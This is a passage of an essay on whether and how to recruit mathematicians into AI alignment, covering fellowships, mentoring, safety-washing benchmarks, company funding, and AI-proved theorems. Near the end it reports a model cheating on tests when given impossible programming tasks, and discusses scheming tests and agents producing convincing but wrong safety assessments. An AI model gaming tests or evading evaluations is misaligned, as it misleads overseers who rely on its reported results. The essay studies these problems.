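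A much more expensive proposal, Colbourn's (2023) *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggested paying Tao and others like him about $5m each to work on alignment for a year. The invitation-only fellowship would begin with a two-week retreat, give fellows access to leading alignment researchers, and perhaps compensate their universities. A panel of alignment researchers would choose the fellows by naming their dream team, which Colbourn hoped would reduce the risk of simply rewarding past fame. He accepted that Yudkowsky's objection might be right, but thought somebody ought to test it. He approached people and organisations privately and found no one willing to run the scheme. By the time he published it, he thought a global moratorium on advanced AI was more urgent.

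Nobody has tested that offer, but there is evidence from other employers. P.'s readers mentioned Abhinav Kumar, a mathematician who left MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, and four Fields medallists whom the Chinese technology company Huawei recruited. These cases are less relevant than they look. Colbourn notes that Huawei's medallists have continued to work on subjects close to their earlier research. A hedge fund also finds out fairly soon whether its mathematicians are making money. A funder who paid a bored mathematician to work on alignment would have no such check, and the mathematician might spend a year proving competent theorems on subjects other than alignment.

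Aaronson is a better test. He had known about the AI risk community since about 2005 and kept his distance. When readers of his blog asked what it would take for him to work on alignment, he said he wanted a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and had an unusual angle on. Money was not the main consideration. He also said he had an "absolutely terrible track record" of working on things because he felt he should. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked if he was serious. After a few conversations, Aaronson took a year's leave. One of P.'s readers reported that Aaronson had provisionally named a price of $500,000 for such a year, a tenth of what Colbourn was proposing.

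Tsimerman went to OpenAI because he was frightened of what AI might do, and Resolution notes that Daniel Murfet of Timaeus gave up tenure to work on alignment. These three cases are consistent with what Yudkowsky's advisers told him, because all three people became interested before they took the job, and a salary let them act on that interest. But the advice was too pessimistic if it led people not to ask, since Leike recruited Aaronson by writing to him.

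Aaronson's case also supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint about legible geniuses. Aaronson admitted that he had waited until systems such as GPT-3 made the subject respectable. He defended this by saying he could think of almost no research programmes that had succeeded over decades while mainstream science opposed them. Many theorists probably think the same way. Now that AI worries so many mathematicians, recruiters have less need to offer extraordinary salaries than they did in 2022.

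Aaronson wanted a question that he might be able to answer, but the most important questions in alignment may not be in that form. A recruiter who offers a neat puzzle attracts people who like neat puzzles, and then has to persuade them to move on to something messier. Gillen, of Resolution's agent foundations team, thinks researchers who lack curiosity easily drift away from the deep confusions that somebody eventually has to resolve. That suggests looking for people who are curious about minds and goals themselves, rather than about one theorem.

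Yudkowsky would put more hope in promising large prizes, to be paid once someone has done good work. Funders wouldn't have to predict who will succeed, and an unknown 24-year-old could win. But somebody has to recognise the good work, and in the same passage of the MIRI essay he says that funders can't do this unless he supervises them closely, which he doesn't have the stamina to do. Prizes would therefore work best for questions that are already precise, where they are least needed.

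### Can anyone show newcomers what matters?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on logical induction at MIRI, is the most pessimistic about onboarding newcomers. In a 2026 discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, someone asked him and several other researchers which problems mathematicians could usefully work on. He answered that he didn't think you could "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter".

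His explanation was partly about temperament. He said people don't seem inclined to let a difficult question develop over time, to make progress while it remains unresolved, or to treat their own key ideas as provisional for years. He offered other possible explanations, including overconfidence and lack of intelligence, and acknowledged that he might be deluded. He also said that three times all the alignment research he knew of from the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem.

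It is hard to imagine evidence that would change this view. If a newcomer produced a result that other researchers admired, Benson-Tilsen could say that it wasn't about the part that matters. Researchers already in the field also fail his standard, so it gives a funder no reason to prefer them to mathematicians. It supports spending the money on something else, and he would like mathematicians to work on enhancing human intelligence.

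But his examples of the patience he finds lacking are encouraging for recruiters. He mentioned Scholze and Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s. Both are mainstream mathematicians. So the temperament he is looking for exists outside alignment, though it is rare, and the practical problem is to find people who have it and interest them in alignment.

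Outsiders may also notice things that insiders have stopped noticing. Aaronson said on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, that reasoning from first principles about what an arbitrarily powerful intelligence would do already had a name, theology. He was uncomfortable saying this as a newcomer. But a field without reliable feedback needs people who will make such criticisms, and a newcomer has put less work into the existing answers.

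### What the training programmes found

Several programmes have tried to train newcomers to research unsettled questions. Few of their participants were established theorists, so the results are only suggestive.

The most ambitious attempt was Refine, which Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran in 2022 to produce researchers with radically new agendas of their own. *What I Learned Running Refine* reports that none of the five participants met that target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly.

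This target was very demanding, and three months may be too short to meet it. Participants published about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, although some of them had worked on alignment before. The organiser mainly blamed recruitment. Refine had advertised on the websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, so the applicants were similar to each other, and it never had a chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. We can therefore learn little from Refine about people from outside the field, because it recruited hardly any.

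The organiser also came to doubt the programme's goal of training people to find out what needs to be done. He thought this was the hardest part of alignment, and that the programme was leaving it to the next generation. The same criticism applies to any institute that hires theorists in the hope that they will work out what to do.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) came closer to testing outsiders. In the summer of 2022 it chose 20 fellows from 121 applicants, mostly with graduate-level research experience in subjects such as physics, neuroscience, philosophy, biology and economics. Only four had any technical background in AI risk. The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group and then twelve weeks on a project with a mentor. The organisers judged that between six and ten of them made interesting progress. The organisers did well at attracting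 philosophers and physicists but badly at attracting legal and political theorists and institutional economists.

The fellows did best with projects on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds, roughly half of which gained momentum. They struggled more with projects about aligning current machine learning systems, and those who succeeded usually already knew some machine learning. PIBBSS explains that the abstract projects asked questions much like those in the fellows' own disciplines, in a vocabulary they shared. Applying evolutionary biology to neural network training required inventing a new vocabulary first.

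The newcomers did better where the questions were vaguer, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But it is easier to believe you are making progress on a vague question, and the organisers and mentors judged the results themselves. Many fellows had published little by the time of the review, and PIBBSS itself says that the benefit of such work to alignment is mostly indirect. The difficulty with machine learning is better evidence, because it disappointed the people who reported it.

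Academic careers also affected what the fellows did. PIBBSS suspects that wanting a publishable paper influenced their choice of topic and made them slower to share early ideas. AFFINE, a month-long seminar for 30 people in 2026, tried to remove that pressure. Its organisers wanted participants to think about the whole alignment problem without producing anything. They said so, but the participants didn't believe them and tried to work out what they secretly wanted. It eventually helped to say bluntly that nobody was there to do anything empirical, or anything on which they could make significant headway in a month.

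Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10. People who have just spent an enjoyable month together tend to give high scores, and the organisers admit they can't measure their real goal.

### How much mentoring do newcomers need?

MATS now has a theory track made up of several groups led by different mentors. Abram Demski, who leads one, says a candidate's fit is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone with deep philosophical ability but little mathematics would struggle to produce or check proofs, and a superb mathematician with no philosophical ability might not understand which assumptions and theorems are useful.

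Because the two scores are multiplied, improving the weaker skill raises the total more. If both skills are scored out of ten, a candidate with 10 for mathematics and 2 for philosophy gets 20, while one with 5 for each gets 25. Each point of philosophy adds 10 to the first candidate's total, while each point of mathematics adds only 2. This is one mentor's rule of thumb for one kind of research, and Demski says that even a lopsided candidate could be an acceptable fit. But the rule implies that an institute hiring eminent mathematicians should spend most of its teaching time on judgement about problems and very little on technique.

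The programmes' organisers have suggested how to do that. In hindsight, the organiser of Conjecture's programme would have started with a broad tour of existing research, exercises in linking a project to its intended effect, and a concentrated effort to find gaps in participants' understanding of the problem. These came too late, so mentors spent much of their time translating participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment. PIBBSS would add machine learning lessons for anyone whose project concerns real neural networks.

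Personal supervision takes fairly few hours. Demski offers each participant an hour a week alone, plus a two-hour group meeting, so four participants would take six hours of his week, not counting time spent reading their work. At the Alignment Research Center, which also takes people through MATS, each participant meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not unusual. Over the ten weeks of the autumn 2026 programme, that comes to between 10 and 30 hours of a mentor's time per person. Participants there also spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

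At the same rate, the 30 mathematicians that MAISI hopes to host would need 30 to 90 hours of mentoring a week. If each mentor could spare five hours a week, MAISI would need 6 to 18 mentors, which is a lot for a field whose specialist theory groups had only a few dozen members in 2025.

Mentors do get something in return. Of the ten who answered PIBBSS's survey, eight said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who said it was better. They mentioned new perspectives, future collaborators and progress on their own research. The mentors had volunteered, and four of the 14 didn't answer, but the survey suggests that time spent mentoring is not entirely lost to research.

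Programmes can also reduce the demand on mentors' time. AFFINE had 19 mentors, some of them there only briefly, and still found that it had too few good ones. It built an app on which participants could offer to explain a topic to each other, and reports that they did most of their learning this way. PIBBSS has considered pairing its fellows with junior AI researchers, which would suit a theorist who needs help with experiments. Neither method replaces an experienced mentor for judging whether a definition captures what matters, because two newcomers can easily convince each other of the same mistake.

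A visitor who stays for one semester has perhaps fifteen weeks. PIBBSS fellows spent six weeks on introductory reading, but they did it at home before the fellowship began. MAISI could also have its visitors do the reading before they arrive.

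## Does recruitment lend AI companies credibility or speed up AI?

A newcomer who achieves nothing uses up a salary and some of a mentor's time, but critics fear that recruiting theorists could also do harm. A famous theorist might make a company look safer than it is. Researchers might win money and praise for safety work that mostly makes AI more capable. People who come to AI through safety might end up in ordinary AI development. Good evidence shows that capability gains are mistaken for safety progress, though that evidence comes from benchmarks rather than theorems. The fears about reputations and careers rest mostly on anecdotes and plausible reasoning.

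### Borrowed reputation

When Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022, people who worried about AI risk reacted fairly mildly. One forum user asked how confident anyone could be that the move was a good idea, given that the employer was OpenAI. Another thought the worst realistic outcome was that Aaronson would give OpenAI unwarranted confidence in how well aligned its systems were. A third would have preferred him to take a year off and share his work with everyone.

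Hiring a celebrated complexity theorist could give the company, as well as the public, unwarranted confidence. Executives may feel that somebody clever is taking care of safety. But a company can employ a theorist and ignore the theorist's results, as OpenAI did when it decided not to deploy Aaronson's watermark.

Tsimerman's move in 2026 drew sharper reactions. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor quoted by BetaKit, compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". A mathematics professor who spoke off the record to Coda Story called it a "dick move". Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told the same outlet that AI companies are in effect claiming in their publicity that they have solved mathematics, the hardest thing there is, and can therefore solve everything. If he is right, companies already use the prestige of mathematics to sell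 their products. A medallist who announces a move to OpenAI hours after the ceremony adds to that prestige, whatever job he does there.

These reactions suggest that some mathematicians were not at all reassured. Legislators and customers might be, and their trust matters more, but nobody seems to have measured whether they are. Researchers could easily test this by showing two groups the same description of a company's safety work, mentioning a Fields medallist to only one group, and asking both how strictly the government should regulate the company.

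A theorem could mislead people in a similar way if a company advertised that its oversight method gives the right answer more than 95 per cent of the time but left out the assumptions about stable arguments and successful training. This is still hypothetical for prover-estimator debate.

Prominent recruits also lend their reputations to the idea that AI is dangerous. According to BetaKit, Tsimerman called AI safety the most important question of our time. A few days after announcing his move, he welcomed an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for American infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development. He had not yet started at OpenAI, so this doesn't show how freely he would speak against an employer's wishes, but the people who wrote the letter already worked at such companies.

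The mathematician who wrote *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* knew of only one other academic mathematician, Tsimerman, who wrote about the risk of extinction. The author had persuaded about 20 people to put the chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent, but only in private conversations with people who already trusted the author. A Fields medallist can reach thousands of strangers. Tsimerman's new institute is the clearest sign so far that a famous recruit can draw in colleagues, although its first full semester has not begun.

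Some mathematicians would rather use their standing against the companies. Max Weinreich of the City University of New York told Coda Story that mathematicians are one of the few groups that can do anything about the risks of the AI boom, and he has urged them to oppose AI's development. Ila Varma of the University of Toronto thinks they can resist the companies' money and influence. She cites a petition to boycott the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which more than 2,600 people signed. But the petition was about the war in Iran, American politics and the risks to visiting academics, so it shows that mathematicians will organise, but not that they would do so against AI companies.

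### Capability research labelled as safety

The best-known evidence of mislabelling comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). *Safetywashing* studied one kind of safety-washing, in which a developer presents a more capable model as a safer one.

They combined each model's results on 12 standard tests of abilities such as general knowledge and mathematics into a single capability score. The score is a weighted sum, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For the study's 26 chat models, it captured about 71 per cent. They then used Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

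| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in scalable oversight experiments) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
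| Human Jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safety rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore improve its results on the first four benchmarks just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were entangled with capability in this way. The last two rows show that more capable models were less safe in some respects, so greater capability didn't improve safety in general.

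A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. Truthfulness matters even if it improves by itself, though safety researchers might then do better to work on something else. A high correlation also doesn't show that anybody misled the public, but Ren and colleagues gave an example of misuse. Google DeepMind had reported results from one version of BBQ, a test of bias, as a measure of safety, although the test's designers had included that version only for comparison.

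Later research has confirmed part of this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. One question in BBQ, a bias test, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. The broad findings held for models from before and after October 2024. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, did measure something distinct.

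The scoring method can also change how closely a safety benchmark appears to track capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models decide whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. Under the official scoring rule, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. In fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how models behave as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety.

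A benchmark can be independent of capability and still miss the most serious dangers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks their designers had already identified.

### Can the same test be applied to theory?

Nobody can calculate a correlation for a theorem, because models aren't scored on theorems. Ren and colleagues left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency and hidden backdoors. They called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research, but they meant long verbal arguments about which work would help with safety, and they didn't examine proofs. Their results apply more directly to experiments in scalable oversight, which often use question-answering tests such as QuALITY.

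A cruder question for funders is whether a developer who cared nothing about safety would want a theoretical result. Such a developer would have little use for the no-coincidence conjecture, and would probably avoid a watermark in case it drove customers away. But it would have a use for debate, because a method that helps people judge difficult answers also helps a company train its models to give better ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT, had the same double effect.

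One of the Alignment Project's grants illustrates the difficulty. Silverstein and Ganguli hope to steer training toward aligned solutions, but UK AISI says their project will also test whether a change to the model's design can "speed up convergence and improve performance". If the steering fails and the design change works, AISI's alignment grant will have funded only faster training and better performance, which every developer wants.

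That wouldn't make the grant dishonest, since nobody knows in advance which part will succeed. Still, Ren and colleagues suggest two reasons to look closely at grants to well-known people. Work by famous safety researchers tends to count as safety research by default, and applicants have an incentive to describe capability research in terms of safety. Both are plausible, but the study didn't measure either.

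### Theorists who move into AI development

*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* prioritizes stopping the author's colleagues from joining AI companies before hearing the case that AI might kill everyone. It calls recruiting them to alignment "much more of a stretch goal". The author thought it would be much easier to talk a substantial fraction of them out of company jobs than to direct them into technical safety work.

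Even that might be hard. One participant in the discussion said that people absorb what they should do more easily than what they shouldn't. Mathematicians may also face a difficulty of their own. The author observed that in mathematics you can usually make some progress on a problem and can hardly ever make it worse, so mathematicians have little practice asking whether their work might do harm.

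When asked for evidence of the exodus, the author said the impression came almost entirely from conversations with other mathematicians. An insider may well be right, but nobody has published a count. The author also attributes the departures to AI proving theorems that might have made people's careers, not to alignment programmes. So there is some evidence that mathematicians are moving to AI companies, but almost none that alignment recruitment is causing it.

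Recruitment could slow AI development or speed it up. Suppose 30 mathematicians spend a semester at a safety institute, and six of them would otherwise have gone on to build more capable AI. The institute persuades three of the six to work on safety. But four others, who would have gone back to teaching, make friends at AI companies and take jobs there. The institute has added one person to AI development, and its organisers might never notice, because they would see only the people who stayed in safety. MAISI could face this problem, since its visitors will work alongside AI developers. It could find out by asking visitors about their plans before they arrive and checking what they are doing two years later.

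Supporters reply that many theorists will join AI companies anyway, so they might as well hear about safety first. The companies have their own ways of attracting mathematicians. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a philanthropy, are committing $15m in money and resources to support mathematicians who evaluate research produced by AI.

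This reply works only if there are safety jobs for the people who want them. A mathematician leaving academia reported that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many. If there are too few safety jobs, publicity about AI risk could make a theorist eager to work on AI when only an AI company is offering them a job.

Leakage can also occur without anyone moving to capabilities work. Resolution says that Irving, who leads its research, helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback and led teams that built Google DeepMind's first large language models. The institute now plans to gather data on how good researchers choose problems, so that AI systems can learn to do it too. A system that was good at choosing alignment problems would probably be good at choosing capability problems.

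Resolution's main safeguard is a dual-use review, a check for results that would also help people build more powerful AI. Otherwise, Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly. Its launch announcement doesn't explain how the review will work. Even if the review blocks a paper, an employee could still take the idea to a new job.

### Company money and independence

AI companies also fund theory research done elsewhere. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5m (about £5.6m), roughly a fifth of the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company has no particular advantage in many kinds of research, and that outsiders should pursue ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working.

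Several arrangements limit OpenAI's influence. Its money went into a common fund, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helped administer the grant. UK AISI ran the selection, using expert reviewers and a moderation board. OpenAI says its contribution did not affect the process and allowed AISI to fund more of the projects it had already vetted. However, the Project's rules let each funder score full proposals by its own criteria, so a company that joined before the next round could have more influence than OpenAI says it had.

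OpenAI's relationship with AISI is more awkward, because AISI tests companies' models for dangerous behaviour and has now accepted money from one of those companies for a programme it runs. The money goes to outside researchers, and there is no sign that it has softened AISI's testing. The AI Safety Fund is one alternative. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies put more than $10m into the fund, and an outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first.

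A company can use a grant for publicity even if the rules for choosing projects are good. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers in April 2026, hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. The timing looks bad, but a company can't organise a fellowship in a few hours, and fellows may do good work whatever the motive for paying them.

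Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they "might need to yell". They expect to find obstacles to alignment as well as solutions, and if they find only obstacles, they think it will be easier to say so loudly from outside. MIRI did something similar in 2024 when it announced that it had lost hope in alignment research, which would have been awkward for a company selling AI to say.

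Resolution currently takes no money from AI companies, and Be Giant describes MAISI as unaffiliated with any of them. But Resolution wants access to the companies' unreleased models, and a company could punish criticism by denying that access, even if it had never funded Resolution. Nothing suggests this has happened. Resolution could reduce the risk by getting access from several companies, or by negotiating terms that don't depend on what it publishes.

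Theorists who do join a company can also protect themselves by asking, before they accept, for a written right to publish evidence that a safety method doesn't work. Few people are in a better position to insist on that than a recent Fields Medalist.

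## If AI can prove theorems, what are human theorists needed for?

AI can now prove difficult new theorems, which only people could do when Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by theoretical computer scientists, reported that OpenAI had written out its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

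On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge still guided the search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered it from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

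Three months earlier, Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had come any closer to a proof. That article quickly went out of date, and a defense of human theorists based on what models can't yet do may as well.

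Less famous results are closer to the work recruited theorists do. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) is about choosing a tree of connections within a network so that no link in the tree carries too much rerouted traffic. Claude Opus 5.5 found the first version of the paper's algorithm and a result showing that the problem is hard if a known conjecture is true. According to the paper, the human authors simplified both, connected the hardness result to earlier work, checked everything and wrote the paper. They had been discussing the problem with a colleague for a couple of years. In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the researchers developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

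If an alignment problem is stated precisely enough for a complexity theorist to start work on it, an AI model can start work on it too, so why pay a professor to do it?

This question poses the biggest problem for the argument from scale, because UK AISI could now try many of its well-defined problems on a model before looking for a theorist. A funder would need a special reason to pay a theorist for a year to improve a bound in a debate protocol.

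However, a proof checker such as Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as stated. That is enough for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians have long agreed on its statement. To prove that a training method produces honest models, someone would first have to define honesty, and Lean would accept a valid proof even if the definition were useless.

### Definitions and false progress

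Resolution suggests the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. Researchers also need to know which theorems and experiments are worth the effort, a skill they learn through long experience and intensive mentoring. Resolution expects that machines can learn this skill too, but said in June that the best people were still clearly better at it.

Resolution therefore expects its research to resemble programming with AI agents, in which people and models build something large together and keep correcting it. It doesn't plan to hand models a list of problems and wait, an approach that works when the problems are already well defined, as when AI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture earlier in 2026.

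RESI also plans to use AI agents throughout its research, including to stress-test definitions and to write and check proofs, so its founders evidently don't think work on definitions is only for people. An agent could look for counterexamples to a proposed definition of safety, and a human theorist could then decide whether to repair or abandon the definition.

Resolution also argues that theory makes it safer to automate research, because it provides a second way to screen out false progress. Suppose a model generates 1,000 changes to a training method, and ten of them really improve alignment. Nine of the ten pass an experimental test, but so do 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. Only 15 per cent of the changes that pass are real improvements. Suppose that checking the changes with a theoretical argument has the same error rates, and that its errors are independent of the experiment's.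 About eight good changes and two or three bad ones would pass both tests, so roughly three quarters would be real improvements.

Most of this benefit disappears if the two tests are wrong in the same cases. A model that designs the experiment and also writes the theoretical argument may build the same misunderstanding into both. A complete formal proof reduces this risk because Lean checks it independently of the model. But the definitions could still be wrong, and much alignment theory will consist of informal arguments that somebody has to judge. A human theorist could be valuable here even if they are no more accurate than the model, as long as they make different mistakes.

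Resolution says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". This overrates proofs about idealised learners, some of which may not apply to real ones. Resolution partly concedes this by adding that its own theories will be toy versions of reality, so an experiment could always strengthen the case.

### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

There is no readable version of the Riemann proof, so mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

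Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had warned about this kind of result in a declaration that Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because whoever solved it had probably found a new idea that others could simplify, teach and use elsewhere. A company that aims directly at the solution may find one without a new idea. The signatories include Scholze and Tao, whom alignment researchers once hoped to recruit.

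The medallists have a professional interest in this view, and they were writing about mathematics in general. But understanding a proof has a practical use in alignment, because real training will satisfy a theorem's assumptions only approximately. Someone who understands the proof can often tell which assumptions can be slightly false without invalidating the conclusion. A formal proof of several million lines lists its assumptions, but nobody can easily see what happens when one of them is slightly false. A theorist who turned that proof into ten readable pages would be doing valuable work, even though a machine had proved the theorem first.

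Sometimes researchers only need the answer. If a model proved that no debate protocol of a certain kind can work, they could stop trying to build one even if they didn't understand every step of the proof.

The declaration is also relevant to how future theorists are trained. Supervisors often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and the medallists say that years of this training also teach students to ask new questions. If models solve all the suitable problems, the next generation may have fewer chances to develop the judgement that Resolution looks for when hiring. This would matter a great deal over 20 years, but not much if superintelligence arrives in two years.

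### Who can judge research done by AI?

Many people hope that AI will eventually do most alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage the work. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. The assessment could be convincing but wrong, and a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed.

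Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Proving a theorem is crisp because experts agree on what counts as success, while deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, are easy for people to judge. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

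They expect the errors in AI research to be harder to catch than those in human research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45 per cent of the time when one company gave it impossible programming tasks. Reviewers can catch most of this cheating for now, but may struggle when the task is hard to check.

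This looks like a good reason to hire more people who can judge research, but it is also a reason to doubt their judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence. Experiments eventually corrected them, but alignment researchers may not get the chance to be corrected this way. A celebrated number theorist also has no record of judging which experiments predict the behaviour of a superintelligent system.

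The paper describes two problems that suit theorists. Debate breaks a question into parts and assumes that the answers can be combined by logic. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings, some of which depend on the same assumptions, and no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily. Designing one that does would require complexity theory and probability. Learning theorists could study when an agent trained on tasks people can judge will also do well on tasks they can't. Both problems still need careful definitions, so a model can't solve them just by proving theorems.

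The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar distinction in April 2025. He expects alignment research to be easier to automate when experiments or formal methods can check it. He expects conceptual research, which includes formalising ideas about agency, describing threats and assembling safety cases, to be harder to automate because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. He counts the original proposal for AI debate as conceptual research. By this reasoning, a recruited theorist's proofs would be easier to automate than their choice of definitions.

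Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. Such a system could run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work, and then help automate conceptual work too. He also noted that models were already better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates. If he is right, human theorists are needed only temporarily, though their work in that time could be important.

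### Are models acquiring research taste?

Models have already acquired some of this judgement. Research taste is skill at judging which questions, definitions and experiments are worth pursuing, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested only the part that concerns experiments. On each of eight machine learning problems, a model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for all participants. Each participant had a 40-hour budget on one graphics chip. Models were compared with the best human attempt at each problem, from a pool of 24 experts.

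Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was about 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it could reach the same score with less than half the computing. Because there were only eight problems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results was doubling only about every 15 months.

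The human experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first repeated an experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this could have been chance.

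None of the 540 model submissions checked for original ideas contained a component that was new to the literature. But none of the human submissions did either, so this is poor evidence that people are more creative. Perhaps new ideas didn't help with these problems.

*TasteVal* doesn't test the choice of problem, which is what Resolution most wants from people, and its problems have clear scores and quick feedback. It therefore doesn't show that a model can choose a good definition of honesty. But models can quite suddenly gain skills that people usually learn through years of practice, as its results show, so a funder shouldn't assume that taste in definitions will remain a human speciality for long.

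Choosing which problems to solve is already an issue with Math for AI Safety, the mathematician Lionel Levine's collection of AI-generated open problems. The collection is more than 100 pages long and covers eight research agendas. A mathematician could now pick a problem from it, solve it with the same models that proposed it, and have a correct theorem within days, even if nobody had asked whether the answer mattered.

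Someone has to read the problems and discard most of them. Reviewing 300 problems at half an hour each would take an experienced alignment researcher 150 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Models could do a first pass, but a model may make the same mistakes about alignment when judging problems as it made when writing them. Newcomers can't do the job alone either, because they find relevance to safety hardest to judge. Automation has therefore made the skills they arrive with less valuable and this judgment, which takes them longest to learn, more valuable.

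### Is there time to train newcomers?

The best public evidence about the pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

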